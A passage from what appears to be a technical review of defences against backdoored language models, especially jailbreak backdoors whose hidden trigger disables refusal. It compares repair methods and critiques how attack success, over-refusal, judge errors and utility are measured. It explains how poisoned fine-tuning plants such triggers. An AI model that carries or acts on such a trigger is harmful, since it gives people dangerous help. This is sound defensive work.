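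Using the midpoint as the baseline is riskier. Suppose a neuron helps the model answer ordinary questions and averages 6 on benign prompts and 0 on harmful ones, so its baseline is 3. If the trigger makes the model process a harmful prompt as though it were benign, the neuron's activation rises to 6 and DeCNIP selects it, even though it is behaving as it normally does on benign prompts. The group's finding about hidden states implies there could be many such neurons.

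DeCNIP usually scales down the selected neurons rather than deleting them, despite the word "pruning" in its name. It multiplies their weights by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with no further training. When $\alpha$ was very low, the backdoor nearly disappeared, but the models lost much of their ability to write code and follow instructions, as one would expect if some selected neurons also help process benign prompts. Above 0.1, utility levelled off and the ASR began to rise. The group gives 0.1 as its default but lists 0.01 in its settings. The difference matters because 0.01 is closer to the range where the models lost much of their ability.

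### DeCNIP's results

The tests covered four attacks on each of five models. Two of the attacks edit the weights directly, which puts them outside Patcher's scope. The 712 harmful requests used in the tests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, and the repair used no prompts from either. The table gives the average ASR over the four attacks, separately for the strings found by the search and the original triggers.

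| Model | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | CROW | DeCNIP, found strings | DeCNIP, original triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.36% | 54.06% | 52.43% | 9.39% | 10.45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.08% | 52.67% | 56.89% | 0.26% | 0.18% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 30.01% | 2.05% | 17.60% | 4.43% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.92% | 1.22% | 48.75% | 0.39% | 1.46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 3.06% | 47.33% | 0.01% | 0.24% |
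| Mean | 65.18% | 22.61% | 44.60% | 2.90% | 2.52% |

DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of the neurons and kept an average of 97% of the models' performance on a coding test, a set of everyday instructions and MT-Bench. It reduced the average ASR in a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 56.53% to 7.33%.

The column for the original triggers is the most informative. If the defender chose the neurons using only the strings from the search, as the method prescribes, then the real trigger must depend on some of the same neurons as gibberish that looks nothing like it. BEEAR relies on a similar overlap when it trains against an artificial shift.

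The CROW column shows how CROW performs against jailbreak backdoors, which its developers did not test. It lowered the average ASR by only about a third, which fits the concern that a trigger can switch off refusal without an abrupt change between layers. But Li and colleagues ran CROW at its default settings, and a higher weight on its consistency penalty might have lowered the ASR further.

In the DeCNIP study, ordinary safety fine-tuning reduced the ASR to about 3% or less in three of the five models, and on Qwen2.5 it slightly outperformed DeCNIP on the original triggers. In Patcher's tests, the ASR stayed at 88% or higher after training on clean refusals. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this gap. The attackers in Patcher's tests also taught the model to refuse each harmful request without the trigger, so clean safety training had little left to correct. Those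 in the DeCNIP study may have weakened refusal more broadly, which clean training can repair.

The repair and at least two of the attacks also used harmful requests from the same public set of 100, JailbreakBench. A real defender would know less about the requests in the poisoned data, although this may matter little if the backdoor works on any harmful request.

### Curvature and low-rank repair of modules

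A backdoor that many MLP blocks store redundantly may involve a great many neurons. A repair can instead target a few modules and limit how each one can change. Lamparth and Reuel tried an early version of this in 2023. Their method, PCP ablation, replaced modules with low-rank matrices built from the principal components of the modules' activations. These matrices kept little more than what the backdoor mechanism needed. By adjusting them, the researchers could remove, insert or modify a backdoor.

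In *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models*, Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) start from a poisoned model and find the modules that pass on the trigger's effect. To do this, they combine activation patching, which tests whether a component's output changes the response, with a measure of curvature. They then apply a low-rank repair to only the most influential modules.

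Curvature describes how sensitive the model's output is to a change in its weights. For a small change $\Delta$, the output probabilities move by approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta}\,\Vert\,p_{\theta+\Delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. If one weight has a curvature of 100 and another of 0.01, changing each by 0.1 gives divergences of 0.5 and 0.00005. Patching shows which modules carry the trigger's signal, and curvature adds an estimate of how much an edit to their weights would do.

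The full matrix is far too large to compute. A 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix has about 4.2 million entries, so its block of $F$ would have nearly 18 trillion. Raftari and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which replaces the block with a product of two small matrices, one summarising the module's inputs and the other the gradients at its output. Together these have about 8.4 million entries.

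A low-rank repair of a weight matrix $W$ usually has the form

$$W' = W + BC,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $C$ only $r$ rows. Whatever the input, the change can move the module's output along at most $r$ directions. With $r = 8$, the defender would adjust 32,768 numbers in the example instead of 4.2 million. NEEDLE's basic edit is an extreme case with $r = 1$, since it changes each matrix along a single direction.

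Raftari and colleagues tested their method on poisoned versions of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with triggers at the start, middle or end of the prompt. They report that the repair substantially suppressed malicious responses while preserving normal behaviour. The prompts were otherwise benign, so the experiments do not show that it can restore refusal of harmful requests. The model is also small. If jailbreak backdoors are as redundant as the ones Li and Kim studied, repairing only a few modules may not be enough.

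### What happens when a method picks the wrong part

Extra tokens harm Patcher less than missing ones do. Gao and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in one Llama model, divided the saliency scores into more than two clusters, and treated the tokens in all but the lowest-scoring cluster as the trigger. This made the method select more and more ordinary words.

| Clusters | Selected tokens that belong to the trigger | Trigger tokens found | ASR after repair | Task accuracy |
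|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 94% | 3% | 93% |
| 3 | 65% | 96% | 3% | 90% |
| 4 | 32% | 98% | 1% | 86% |

With four clusters, two-thirds of the selected tokens were ordinary words. The repair still worked, but accuracy fell by seven points, presumably because the model had learned to associate ordinary words with harmful requests. If the method misses the trigger altogether, the inserted tokens do not activate the backdoor, and the training amounts to the version without triggered prompts, which left an ASR of at least 88%. A defender can check for this before training by adding the recovered tokens to other harmful requests. If the model keeps refusing, the tokens are probably wrong or incomplete.

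DeCNIP has no training stage to compensate for choosing the wrong neurons. If it weakens neurons that the model needs for ordinary answers, the damage remains, as it did when $\alpha$ was very low. Weakening neurons that support refusal would be worse, because the model might then comply with harmful requests that contain no trigger, and the utility tests would not reveal this. If DeCNIP misses some of the neurons that the attacker's trigger uses, the gibberish string, which is all the defender can test, may stop working while the real trigger still works.

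A wrong choice of module could be harder to notice. Training can sometimes teach one module to cancel a signal that another writes, so a low-rank repair in the wrong place might restore the right responses but leave the source of the backdoor intact. Later fine-tuning could then undo the cancellation and bring the backdoor back. Raftari and colleagues use patching to avoid this mistake, but the Gaperon experiments showed that a component can look important under patching without being needed for the behaviour.

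## What clean and triggered prompts each measure

Most of the results so far are attack success rates (ASR) on triggered prompts. For a jailbreak backdoor, these rates cover only one of the four kinds of prompt a repaired model will receive. A low ASR can also come from a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense, and a rate of zero may only mean the test was small. To tell a real repair from these cases, a tester needs a rate for each kind of prompt, a sound way to score answers, enough prompts, and the right models for comparison.

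### A rate for each kind of prompt

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that the model complies with when the trigger is present, and harmful compliance on clean prompts is the share it complies with when the trigger is absent. Papers on other backdoors report an accidental trigger rate, the share of clean prompts on which the attacker's behaviour appears. For a jailbreak backdoor, that behaviour is compliance with a harmful request, so the accidental trigger rate is the same as harmful compliance on clean prompts.

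The tester counts refusals of benign requests. Over-refusal on clean prompts shows whether the model has become too cautious in general, and over-refusal on triggered prompts shows whether it has learned to refuse because of the trigger. The invented models below show why all four rates are necessary.

| Invented model | ASR, triggered harmful | Compliance, clean harmful | Gap | Refusals, clean benign | Refusals, triggered benign |
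|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 90% | 2% | 88 | 3% | 3% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Refuses whenever the trigger appears | 0% | 2% | −2 | 3% | 95% |
| Trigger still partly works | 12% | 2% | 10 | 3% | 3% |
| Refusal weakened in general | 12% | 12% | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| Good repair | 2% | 2% | 0 | 3% | 3% |

Ranked by ASR alone, the two best models are the one that refuses everything and the one that refuses any prompt containing the trigger. Two other models both have an ASR of 12%, but the trigger still adds 10 percentage points in one and nothing in the other, which needs ordinary safety training instead of a backdoor repair. The gap between triggered and clean compliance measures the trigger's remaining effect, but it can also mislead on its own, since a model that complies with every harmful request has a gap of zero.

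The gap changes how to interpret some results for NEEDLE. After the repair, Kim and colleagues measured how often the attacker's behaviour appeared on 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts.

| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma, triggered | Gemma, clean | Qwen, triggered | Qwen, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Targeted refusal, word | 0% | 0% | 11.5% | 1.5% |
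| Targeted refusal, year | 6.5% | 1.0% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

For the insult backdoors, the insult rate is no higher with the trigger than without it, so the trigger has no remaining effect detectable by this test. Some of the apparent insults may be scoring errors. The group counted any response containing "negative" or "stupid", regardless of case, so an ordinary answer about negative numbers would count as an insult. In three of the four models with a targeted-refusal backdoor, the trigger still has a clear effect.

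The targeted-refusal rows also measure over-refusal, because the backdoor there makes the model refuse benign requests. The same test would work on a repaired jailbreak backdoor, but neither Zeng and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues include over-refusal rates in their main results. The test should include benign requests that sound harmful, such as those in XSTest, a public test suite for exaggerated caution. Gao and colleagues used XSTest as an alternative source of repair data. A tester could run such a suite with and without the trigger, provided the defender had not trained on it.

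### Keyword lists and graded judges

Keyword matching takes the least compute of any way to score answers to harmful requests. BEEAR's phrase list and the tests of circuit breakers showed that it can miss a harmful answer that contains a listed refusal phrase, and that it can count nonsense as compliance. It can also mistake a refusal in unusual words for compliance.

A graded judge, usually another language model, scores how harmful the answer is. The result depends on which scores the tester counts. BEEAR's GPT-4 rate counts only answers that get the top score on a scale of 1 to 5.

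The choice matters for the second human-feedback model that Zeng and colleagues repaired. On 120 triggered prompts, its ASR was 2.50% (three answers) by keywords and 0.83% (one answer) by the judge. The average score of 1.24 implies that at least nine other answers were partly harmful, with scores between 2 and 4. The 120 scores add up to about 149, which is 29 more than if every answer had scored 1. The one answer that scored 5 accounts for four of those extra points, and each of the others can add at most three, so the remaining 25 points must come from at least nine answers.

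GPT-4 therefore rated at least ten answers, or 8.3%, as worse than benign. Only three answers lacked a refusal phrase, so at least seven of the ten contained one. These may be refusals that gave away some harmful detail, or harmless answers that GPT-4 rated too harshly. The same model's answers to clean prompts averaged 1.03, so the trigger probably still had a small effect that neither ASR figure reflects.

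The average is also a check on the reported ASR. If a share $s$ of the answers scored 5 and the rest scored at least 1, the average $m$ must satisfy

$$m \geq 1 + 4s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s \leq \frac{m-1}{4}.$$

Two of BEEAR's reported results break this rule. For the model with a 12-token trigger at the start of the prompt, the average after the repair was 1.22, which allows an ASR of at most 5.5%, but the reported ASR is 7.50%. In the comparison with artificial trigger text, the average after using a 3-token string was 2.54, which allows at most 38.5%, but the reported ASR is 55%. BEEAR still worked far better than the 3-token string despite these errors, but small differences between its GPT-4 rates deserve little weight.

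### Checking that the answer does what the request asked

An answer can be unsafe without helping the person who asked, for example if a model responds to a request for malware with a violent rant. Gao and colleagues therefore used Llama Guard 3 to check whether each answer was unsafe, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to check whether the unsafe answers followed the specific harmful request. Only answers that met both conditions counted towards the ASR.

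This excludes unsafe text unrelated to the request, which is appropriate because a jailbreak backdoor is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. It also tends to lower the ASR, because the second judge can remove answers from the count but cannot restore harmful ones that the first judge missed. Suppose the first judge flags 90% of truly harmful answers, and the second flags 95% of those that reach it. Together they find 85.5%, so a true ASR of 10% would appear as about 8.6%.

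The group used only the first step for ordinary jailbreak attacks, which contain no trigger. To calculate the gap between triggered and clean compliance, a tester has to score both sets of answers the same way. Applying the second step only to the triggered answers would lower only their compliance rate and hide part of the trigger's effect.

### Why the opening of an answer is not enough

Any method a tester uses should cover the whole answer. A model may apologize and then supply the harmful content anyway, as happened with the backdoors in one of Locphylax's tests. Other answers start with "Sure" and then turn into a refusal or a harmless general discussion.

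Scoring the opening of a response would be especially misleading for repairs that train on it. BEEAR looks for perturbations that make the model say "Sure", so a test for that word would measure the training target instead of harm. Patcher trains the model to produce a fixed refusal sentence, and the proof by Gao and colleagues gives a minimum for the average probability of that sentence. The proof does not restrict what the model writes after the sentence unless the sentence includes the end-of-response marker.

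Limiting the length of answers can have the same effect as scoring only the opening. Kim and colleagues capped most answers at 256 tokens when they measured the ASR. That is ample for a backdoor that produces "You are stupid!", but it could miss a jailbreak that follows a long disclaimer. In the Patcher experiments, the longest third of the reported unsafe responses averaged 714 tokens. Kim and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens in their safety test on harmful requests, which would also be a safer limit for testing jailbreak backdoors.

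### How a judge's mistakes affect low rates

A judge's mistakes matter most when the true ASR is close to zero. If $p$ is the true rate, $s$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the expected result is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.02$, a backdoor that works on 90% of prompts has a measured ASR of 81.2%, a difference that hardly affects the conclusion. After a perfect repair, $p$ is zero but the measured ASR is still 2%. If a repair leaves a true ASR of 1%, the measured ASR is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the apparent successes are mistakes by the judge.

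Testing a model that never had a backdoor can show how much of a low ASR is unrelated to the trigger. Gao and colleagues found an ASR of 1% to 2% in Llama models without a backdoor, which they attribute to imperfect alignment, though false alarms by the judges could also contribute. After repair with Patcher, most backdoored Llama models have an ASR of 0% or 1%, so they are about as safe on this test as models that never had a backdoor.

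The judge's error rates may change after a repair. A backdoored model usually complies openly, but a repaired model may produce more borderline answers, such as a refusal followed by a few useful hints. A judge that classifies open compliance well may do worse on these borderline answers. People should therefore check a sample of the repaired model's answers, including some that the judge called safe, because checking only the flagged answers cannot reveal harm the judge missed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human verification and recommend it for future work.

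### What a result of zero can rule out

Even with a perfect judge, a test covers only a sample of possible requests. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Number of prompts | Upper bound if none succeed |
|---|---|
| 17 | 16.2% |
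| 120 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 749 | 0.4% |

BEEAR's test of unsafe code had 17 tasks. Unsafe answers fell from eight to none, which is good evidence that the repair had an effect, but the true rate afterwards could still be as high as 16%. If the backdoor still worked on a tenth of tasks, a test of this size would miss it about one time in six. To bring the upper limit below 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts with no unsafe answers.

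The same reasoning applies to small counts above zero. For BEEAR's second human-feedback model, one success in 120 under one scoring method gives an upper bound of 3.9%, and three under the other give 6.3%. Sampling error is therefore larger than the difference between the two results, although the methods also measure different things.

These bounds assume that the prompts are independent. If the 120 prompts were 40 requests in three versions each, and the model responded to all three versions the same way, the bound would be 7.2% instead of 2.5%. The bounds also apply only to the method used to generate answers in the test. Kim and colleagues used the most probable next token every time, which gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Many chatbots choose at random from several likely tokens, so a model that refused in the test might occasionally comply in use. A tester can estimate this risk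 by generating several answers to each prompt.

The gap has its own sampling error. It is best to use the same requests with and without the trigger, since some requests are easier to refuse than others. Suppose that, of 120 harmful requests, the model complies with nine only when the trigger is present and with three only when it is absent. The gap is $(9-3)/120$, or 5 percentage points. Requests that get the same result both times cancel out. The standard error is

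$$\frac{\sqrt{9 + 3 - (9-3)^2/120}}{120} \approx 2.9 \text{ points},$$

which gives an approximate 95% interval from −0.6 to 10.6 points. A gap of this size in this test would not establish that the trigger still works.

### What utility scores can show

Utility benchmarks can reveal damage that the ASR does not. In one variant of Patcher, Gao and colleagues replaced the KL terms with a penalty on changes to the weights. The variant's ASR was as good as the full method's, at most 2% for all five attacks. But its accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews was only 49%, about the same as guessing.

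Scores depend on the type of benchmark. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model never has to write anything. A model that could no longer follow instructions, or that refused every request, could still do well on them. Kim and colleagues' results for CROW show how far the scores can diverge on a Gemma model with a backdoor that inserts code when the prompt states the year.

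| Benchmark | What it tests | Before repair | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple-choice science | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice general knowledge | 57.0% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | Writing solutions to maths problems | 75.3% | 50.9% |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 74.3% | 32.4% |

The three multiple-choice scores barely changed, while instruction following fell by more than half. MMLU alone would have shown almost no harm. The small loss of MMLU accuracy after latent adversarial training is therefore also weak evidence about the quality of the model's written answers.

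None of these benchmarks measures over-refusal well. Film reviews, school maths and science questions are unlike anything a model would normally refuse, so an overcautious model could still answer them all.

An increase in utility is also hard to interpret, because the attack may have lowered the score. In BEEAR's model with the 2-token trigger at the start, the repair recovered only 22% of the drop in MT-Bench score that the attack had caused. An increase does not show that the backdoor is gone, either. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, plain fine-tuning on 100 clean examples raised the average benchmark score of many models, including the Qwen model with inserted code and the year trigger, whose ASR stayed at 99%.

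### What closeness to the backdoored model can show

To see whether a repair changes a model more than it needs to, Kim and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the repaired and backdoored models. They took responses that the backdoored model had written to clean prompts and averaged the KL divergence over the tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\,\Vert\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big).$$

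Here $\theta$ is the backdoored model, $\theta'$ the repaired one, and $y$ a response to prompt $x$. A value of zero means the two models give identical probabilities at every token. NEEDLE averaged 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, while the other repairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.73.

On clean benign prompts, a low value is good evidence that the repair has preserved ordinary behaviour, assuming the backdoored model still behaved well on those prompts. It is not evidence that the backdoor is gone, because leaving the model unchanged would give a perfect score of zero.

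The results on triggered prompts make this clear. The table compares five repairs of the Qwen model with inserted code and the year trigger.

| Repair | KL on triggered prompts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 0.0030 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger in the prompts | 0.0696 | 90% |
| CROW | 0.0783 | 87% |
| BD-VAX | 0.1260 | 33% |
| NEEDLE | 0.7709 | 0% |

The repairs that stayed closest to the backdoored model removed the least of the backdoor. Kim and colleagues warn that a lower value on triggered prompts does not mean better removal. A high value does not prove success either, because a model that wrote nonsense would also score high. Their definition of a good repair suggests that a more useful test would compare the repaired model on a triggered prompt with the backdoored model on the clean version of the same prompt.

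Even on clean prompts, the average can hide an important change. Suppose a backdoored model has a 60% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request and a 40% chance of starting to refuse, and a repair changes these to 5% and 95%. This is a large improvement in safety, but the KL measure treats it as a departure from the original:

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.05} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.95} \approx 1.14.$$

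If the response has 100 tokens and the models agree on all the others, the average is only 0.011. A change that decides whether the model complies can have almost no effect on the average, so a repair that made the model less safe could be hard to detect.

Measuring KL only on harmless prompts can completely hide a model's weakened refusal of harmful ones. Kim and colleagues measured KL on clean prompts using ordinary instructions or coding requests. Among NEEDLE's 12 main results, the lowest KL on these prompts was 0.0082, for the Gemma model with targeted refusal and the word trigger. That model also had the largest rise in harmful responses to clean harmful prompts, at 9.1 percentage points. The repair had barely changed its answers to everyday requests but had weakened its refusal of harmful ones.

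### Models for comparison

A tester needs the backdoored model to measure what the repair changed, and a model that never had the backdoor to measure what the attack changed. This clean model should have gone through the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, since even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusal. The tester can also apply the repair to a copy of the clean model to measure how much it degrades a model with no backdoor.

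Gao and colleagues tested all of these. The table gives task accuracy for two of their experiments on Llama. One combined the POLISHED attack with training to classify news articles, and the other combined Rando and Tramèr's attack with training to judge film reviews.

| Model | News, POLISHED | Film reviews, Rando and Tramèr |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 95% |
| Clean, then repaired | 90% | 93% |
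| Backdoored | 79% | 95% |
| Backdoored, then repaired | 74% | 93% |

For film reviews, the attack did not measurably lower accuracy, and the repair lowered it by two points whether or not the model had a backdoor. For news, the attack lowered accuracy by 11 points and the repair lowered it by another five, though the repair did not lower the clean model's accuracy. Comparing only the last two rows would miss the 11-point loss from the attack. Patcher is unlikely to recover that loss because its KL terms keep the model close to the backdoored version.

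Applying a repair method to a clean model can also show whether the method itself makes the model less safe. One baseline fine-tunes the model with a cap on the change to any single weight. In a clean model trained on maths problems, it raised harmful compliance from 2% to 5%. The increase is small and could partly be noise, but testing only backdoored models could not separate this increase from the backdoor's remaining effect.

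Kim and colleagues' tables include no model without a backdoor, which makes some gains ambiguous. BD-VAX raised the average benchmark score of the two Qwen models with insult backdoors from about 64% to 69%. Qwen models with targeted-refusal backdoors scored 70% to 71% before repair. The insult attacks had therefore probably damaged these models, and BD-VAX may only have restored part of the lost performance.

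Safety scores have the same problem, because even before repair, the backdoored models differed widely in how often they complied with clean harmful prompts.

The backdoor can make a model look safer than it is. Kim and colleagues found that models trained on the public dataset for targeted refusal often gave the attacker's refusal without the trigger, particularly on harmful prompts. Removing the backdoor would also remove some of those refusals, so a successful repair would seem to reduce safety. To limit this, the group added harmful prompts with ordinary safe refusals to the training data, both with and without the trigger. Comparison with a clean model would show more directly how much refusal came from the backdoor.

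### Test prompts that resemble the repair data

A repair may work better on requests similar to those used to train it. BEEAR used different prompts for repair and testing, but both sets came from AdvBench and probably share a style. The low ASR shows that the repair generalises to new AdvBench requests, which is easier than generalising to requests that real users write.

Gao and colleagues separated the sources more fully by taking Patcher's repair prompts from BeaverTails and its test prompts from StrongREJECT, both public datasets. However, the attacker's poisoned examples also came from BeaverTails, so the defender's prompts resembled the attacker's, although the two sets shared no examples. Trials with repair data from other sources, including XSTest, address this concern because changing the source made little difference.

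Kim and colleagues built NEEDLE's refusal subspace from responses to the training prompts of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and used the WildGuard classifier to decide which responses were refusals. They then measured safety on the dataset's test prompts with the same classifier. If WildGuard consistently mistakes some kind of evasive answer for a refusal, the repair could preserve that behaviour and the test could count it as safe. Scoring the same answers with a different judge would expose such an error, and testing on harmful requests from another dataset would show whether the preserved refusal extends beyond WildGuardMix.

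## How the repairs fare on other models, triggers and attacks

A group that tests its own repair chooses the models, triggers and settings, and later tests by other groups show that the results depend heavily on these choices. CROW nearly eliminated refusal backdoors in Llama-2 but left them almost intact in a Qwen model. On jailbreak backdoors, its results range from near-complete removal to no effect. Experiments on image classifiers also show that a repair can disable the trigger the tester knows about while other inputs still produce the attacker's behaviour.

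### CROW, BD-VAX and fine-tuning in a competitor's tests

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with CROW, BD-VAX and two kinds of fine-tuning on the same 12 backdoored models. Both kinds used 100 ordinary instructions and answers, but one added the attacker's trigger to every prompt. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) after each repair, over all six attacks on a model and over the two triggers for each behaviour.

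| Model and repair | All six attacks | Insult | Targeted refusal | Inserted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CROW | 5.00% | 0.75% | 13.00% | 1.25% |
| Gemma, BD-VAX | 37.58% | 7.75% | 84.00% | 21.00% |
| Gemma, clean fine-tuning | 69.25% | 11.25% | 100% | 96.50% |
| Gemma, fine-tuning with trigger | 29.42% | 0% | 0.50% | 87.75% |
| Qwen, CROW | 63.25% | 5.50% | 93.00% | 91.25% |
| Qwen, BD-VAX | 27.75% | 1.00% | 28.75% | 53.50% |
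| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 65.42% | 1.75% | 95.75% | 98.75% |
| Qwen, fine-tuning with trigger | 29.58% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 87.75% |

Hardly any individual model has an ASR close to the overall averages. After clean fine-tuning, each Qwen model had an ASR below 4% or above 91%. The standard deviation between attacks was 41 percentage points for CROW on Qwen, 35 for BD-VAX on Gemma, and more than 40 for clean fine-tuning on both.

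Clean fine-tuning alone removed most of the insult backdoors, so a repair's success on "You are stupid!" is weak evidence that the repair works. The inserted-code backdoors are more informative about jailbreak backdoors because both kinds need a particular type of request as well as the trigger. The attacker's data trained the models to insert the code only when a coding request contained the trigger, and to answer other triggered requests normally.

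This probably explains why fine-tuning with the trigger failed on these backdoors. It added the trigger to general instructions, most of which the models already answered correctly, so it had few errors to correct. A defender who added a jailbreak trigger only to benign requests would have the same problem. When Gao and colleagues left triggered harmful requests out of Patcher's training data, the jailbreak backdoors survived too.

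CROW's low ASR on Gemma came with large losses in capability and safety. Performance on ordinary benchmarks fell by an average of 14.80% relative to the backdoored models, compared with 4.49% on Qwen. The share of clean harmful prompts that drew a harmful response rose by an average of 19.78 percentage points on Gemma. In the targeted-refusal models, some of this increase may come from losing refusals that the backdoor itself produced. That cannot explain the increase in the two Gemma models with inserted code, where the rate rose from about 23% to 54% and 50%. Clean fine-tuning raised the rate in those two models to 38% and 35%.

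These comparisons come from the developers of a competing method. NEEDLE and one of the fine-tuning baselines use the trigger, but CROW and BD-VAX have to work without it. Kim and colleagues mostly used the settings recommended by each method's developers and describe no search for better ones on Gemma or Qwen. After numerical failures on Gemma, they also ran CROW in different number formats on the two models, which may explain some of the difference between its results on them. With inserted code, the best competing repair on Qwen left an ASR of 74% for one trigger and 33% for the other, but on Gemma CROW left only 2.5% and 0%. Their summary gives the Qwen figures as if they applied to both models.

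Even so, a repair's reported attack success rate (ASR) may not carry over to another model. Li and Kim had used BD-VAX to reduce the ASR of refusal backdoors to 7% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the same method left it at 84% in Gemma.

### Jailbreak backdoors in BackdoorLLM

None of those 12 models had a jailbreak backdoor. In *BackdoorLLM*, a public benchmark of attacks and defences, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested several defences on refusal and jailbreak backdoors. They planted the backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat using five data-poisoning methods. For the jailbreak backdoors, they fine-tuned the model on 400 harmful requests containing the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and 400 without it, paired with safe answers.

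| Defence | ASR, refusal backdoors | ASR, jailbreak backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Storing weights in 4 bits | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning half the weights | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Changing the sampling temperature | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |

Only CleanGen clearly reduced the jailbreak backdoors. It uses a reference model to replace suspicious tokens as the backdoored model generates text, but it is not a repair because it leaves the weights unchanged.

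The starting rate for jailbreak backdoors should be 84.24%, the average of the results for the jailbreak attacks, not the 96.14% given in the benchmark's table of defences. The figures behind the 96.14% match, attack by attack, those for a different backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment. Li and colleagues also write that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes raised the ASR, which is true only if the lower figures are correct. Measured from 84.24%, CROW made no difference, whereas a starting rate of 96.14% would mean it had a modest effect.

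The BackdoorLLM tests gave CROW's consistency penalty a weight of 11, the highest that Min and colleagues tried in their own jailbreak experiment. A weak setting therefore doesn't explain CROW's poor result in these tests, though it may in the DeCNIP comparison. Two researchers worked on both BackdoorLLM and CROW, so they had no obvious reason to make CROW look bad.

Li and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because the trigger always leads to the same response, while each jailbroken answer is different. They also suspect that fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens the model's safety alignment. They did not test these explanations separately, but the rise in harmful responses in the Gemma models is consistent with the second.

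A perfect repair would not have brought these rates to zero, because even before any poisoning the model was counted as complying with 21% of clean harmful prompts and 26% of triggered ones. The backdoored models complied with 33% of clean prompts on average. The benchmark gives no clean-prompt rates after the defences. It measures side effects only by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text but would not reveal whether it refuses harmless requests.

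Putting CROW's results side by side shows that both the model and the behaviour matter.

| Source of the test | Model | Backdoors | ASR before | ASR after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROW's developers | Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 92.09% | 4.72% |
| CROW's developers | Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.28% | 1.72% |
| BackdoorLLM | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal | 84.09% | 4.66% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | Refusal | 100% | 13.00% |
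| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Refusal | 98.25% | 93.00% |
| BackdoorLLM | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Jailbreak | 84.24% | 85.62% |
| DeCNIP's developers | Average of five models | Jailbreak | 65.18% | 44.60% |

BEEAR's developers reported an ASR of at most 9.16% after repair on their seven jailbreak backdoors, but neither BackdoorLLM nor the NEEDLE study tested it. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR ranged from 0.5% to 97.6% after BEEAR and from 4.8% to 96.6% after CROW, depending on the attack. A defender who does not know which attack planted the backdoor cannot tell from these ranges how well either repair will work on their model.

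### Other triggers for the same behaviour

Most of these tests use the attacker's original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) tests whether other inputs can still activate the backdoor after a defence has disabled that trigger. The experiments use two standard image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, which are much smaller than current language models. A backdoor in an image classifier makes it assign any picture with the trigger to a class that the attacker chose.

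The group took the vector of 512 features that the classifier computes just before its final layer. They calculated a direction $d$ from the vector's averages over clean pictures and over the same pictures with the trigger, as researchers do for language models. To check that $d$ affects the output, they added increasing amounts of it to the features of 100 clean pictures. The average probability of the attacker's class rose from about 7% to 90% at six-tenths of the shift that the trigger causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

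They then searched for small changes to each picture that would produce the attacker's class and move the features along $d$. They call a successful change an alternative trigger. A tester can recalculate $d$ after a defence and repeat the search on the repaired model. However, the published results after defence are success rates, which do not show how $d$ changed.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on images from ten classes, where random guessing would be about 10% accurate. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean model.

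| Original trigger | BAN, original | BAN, alternative | NAD, original | NAD, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small white square | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Warping of the picture | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Faint overlaid image | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
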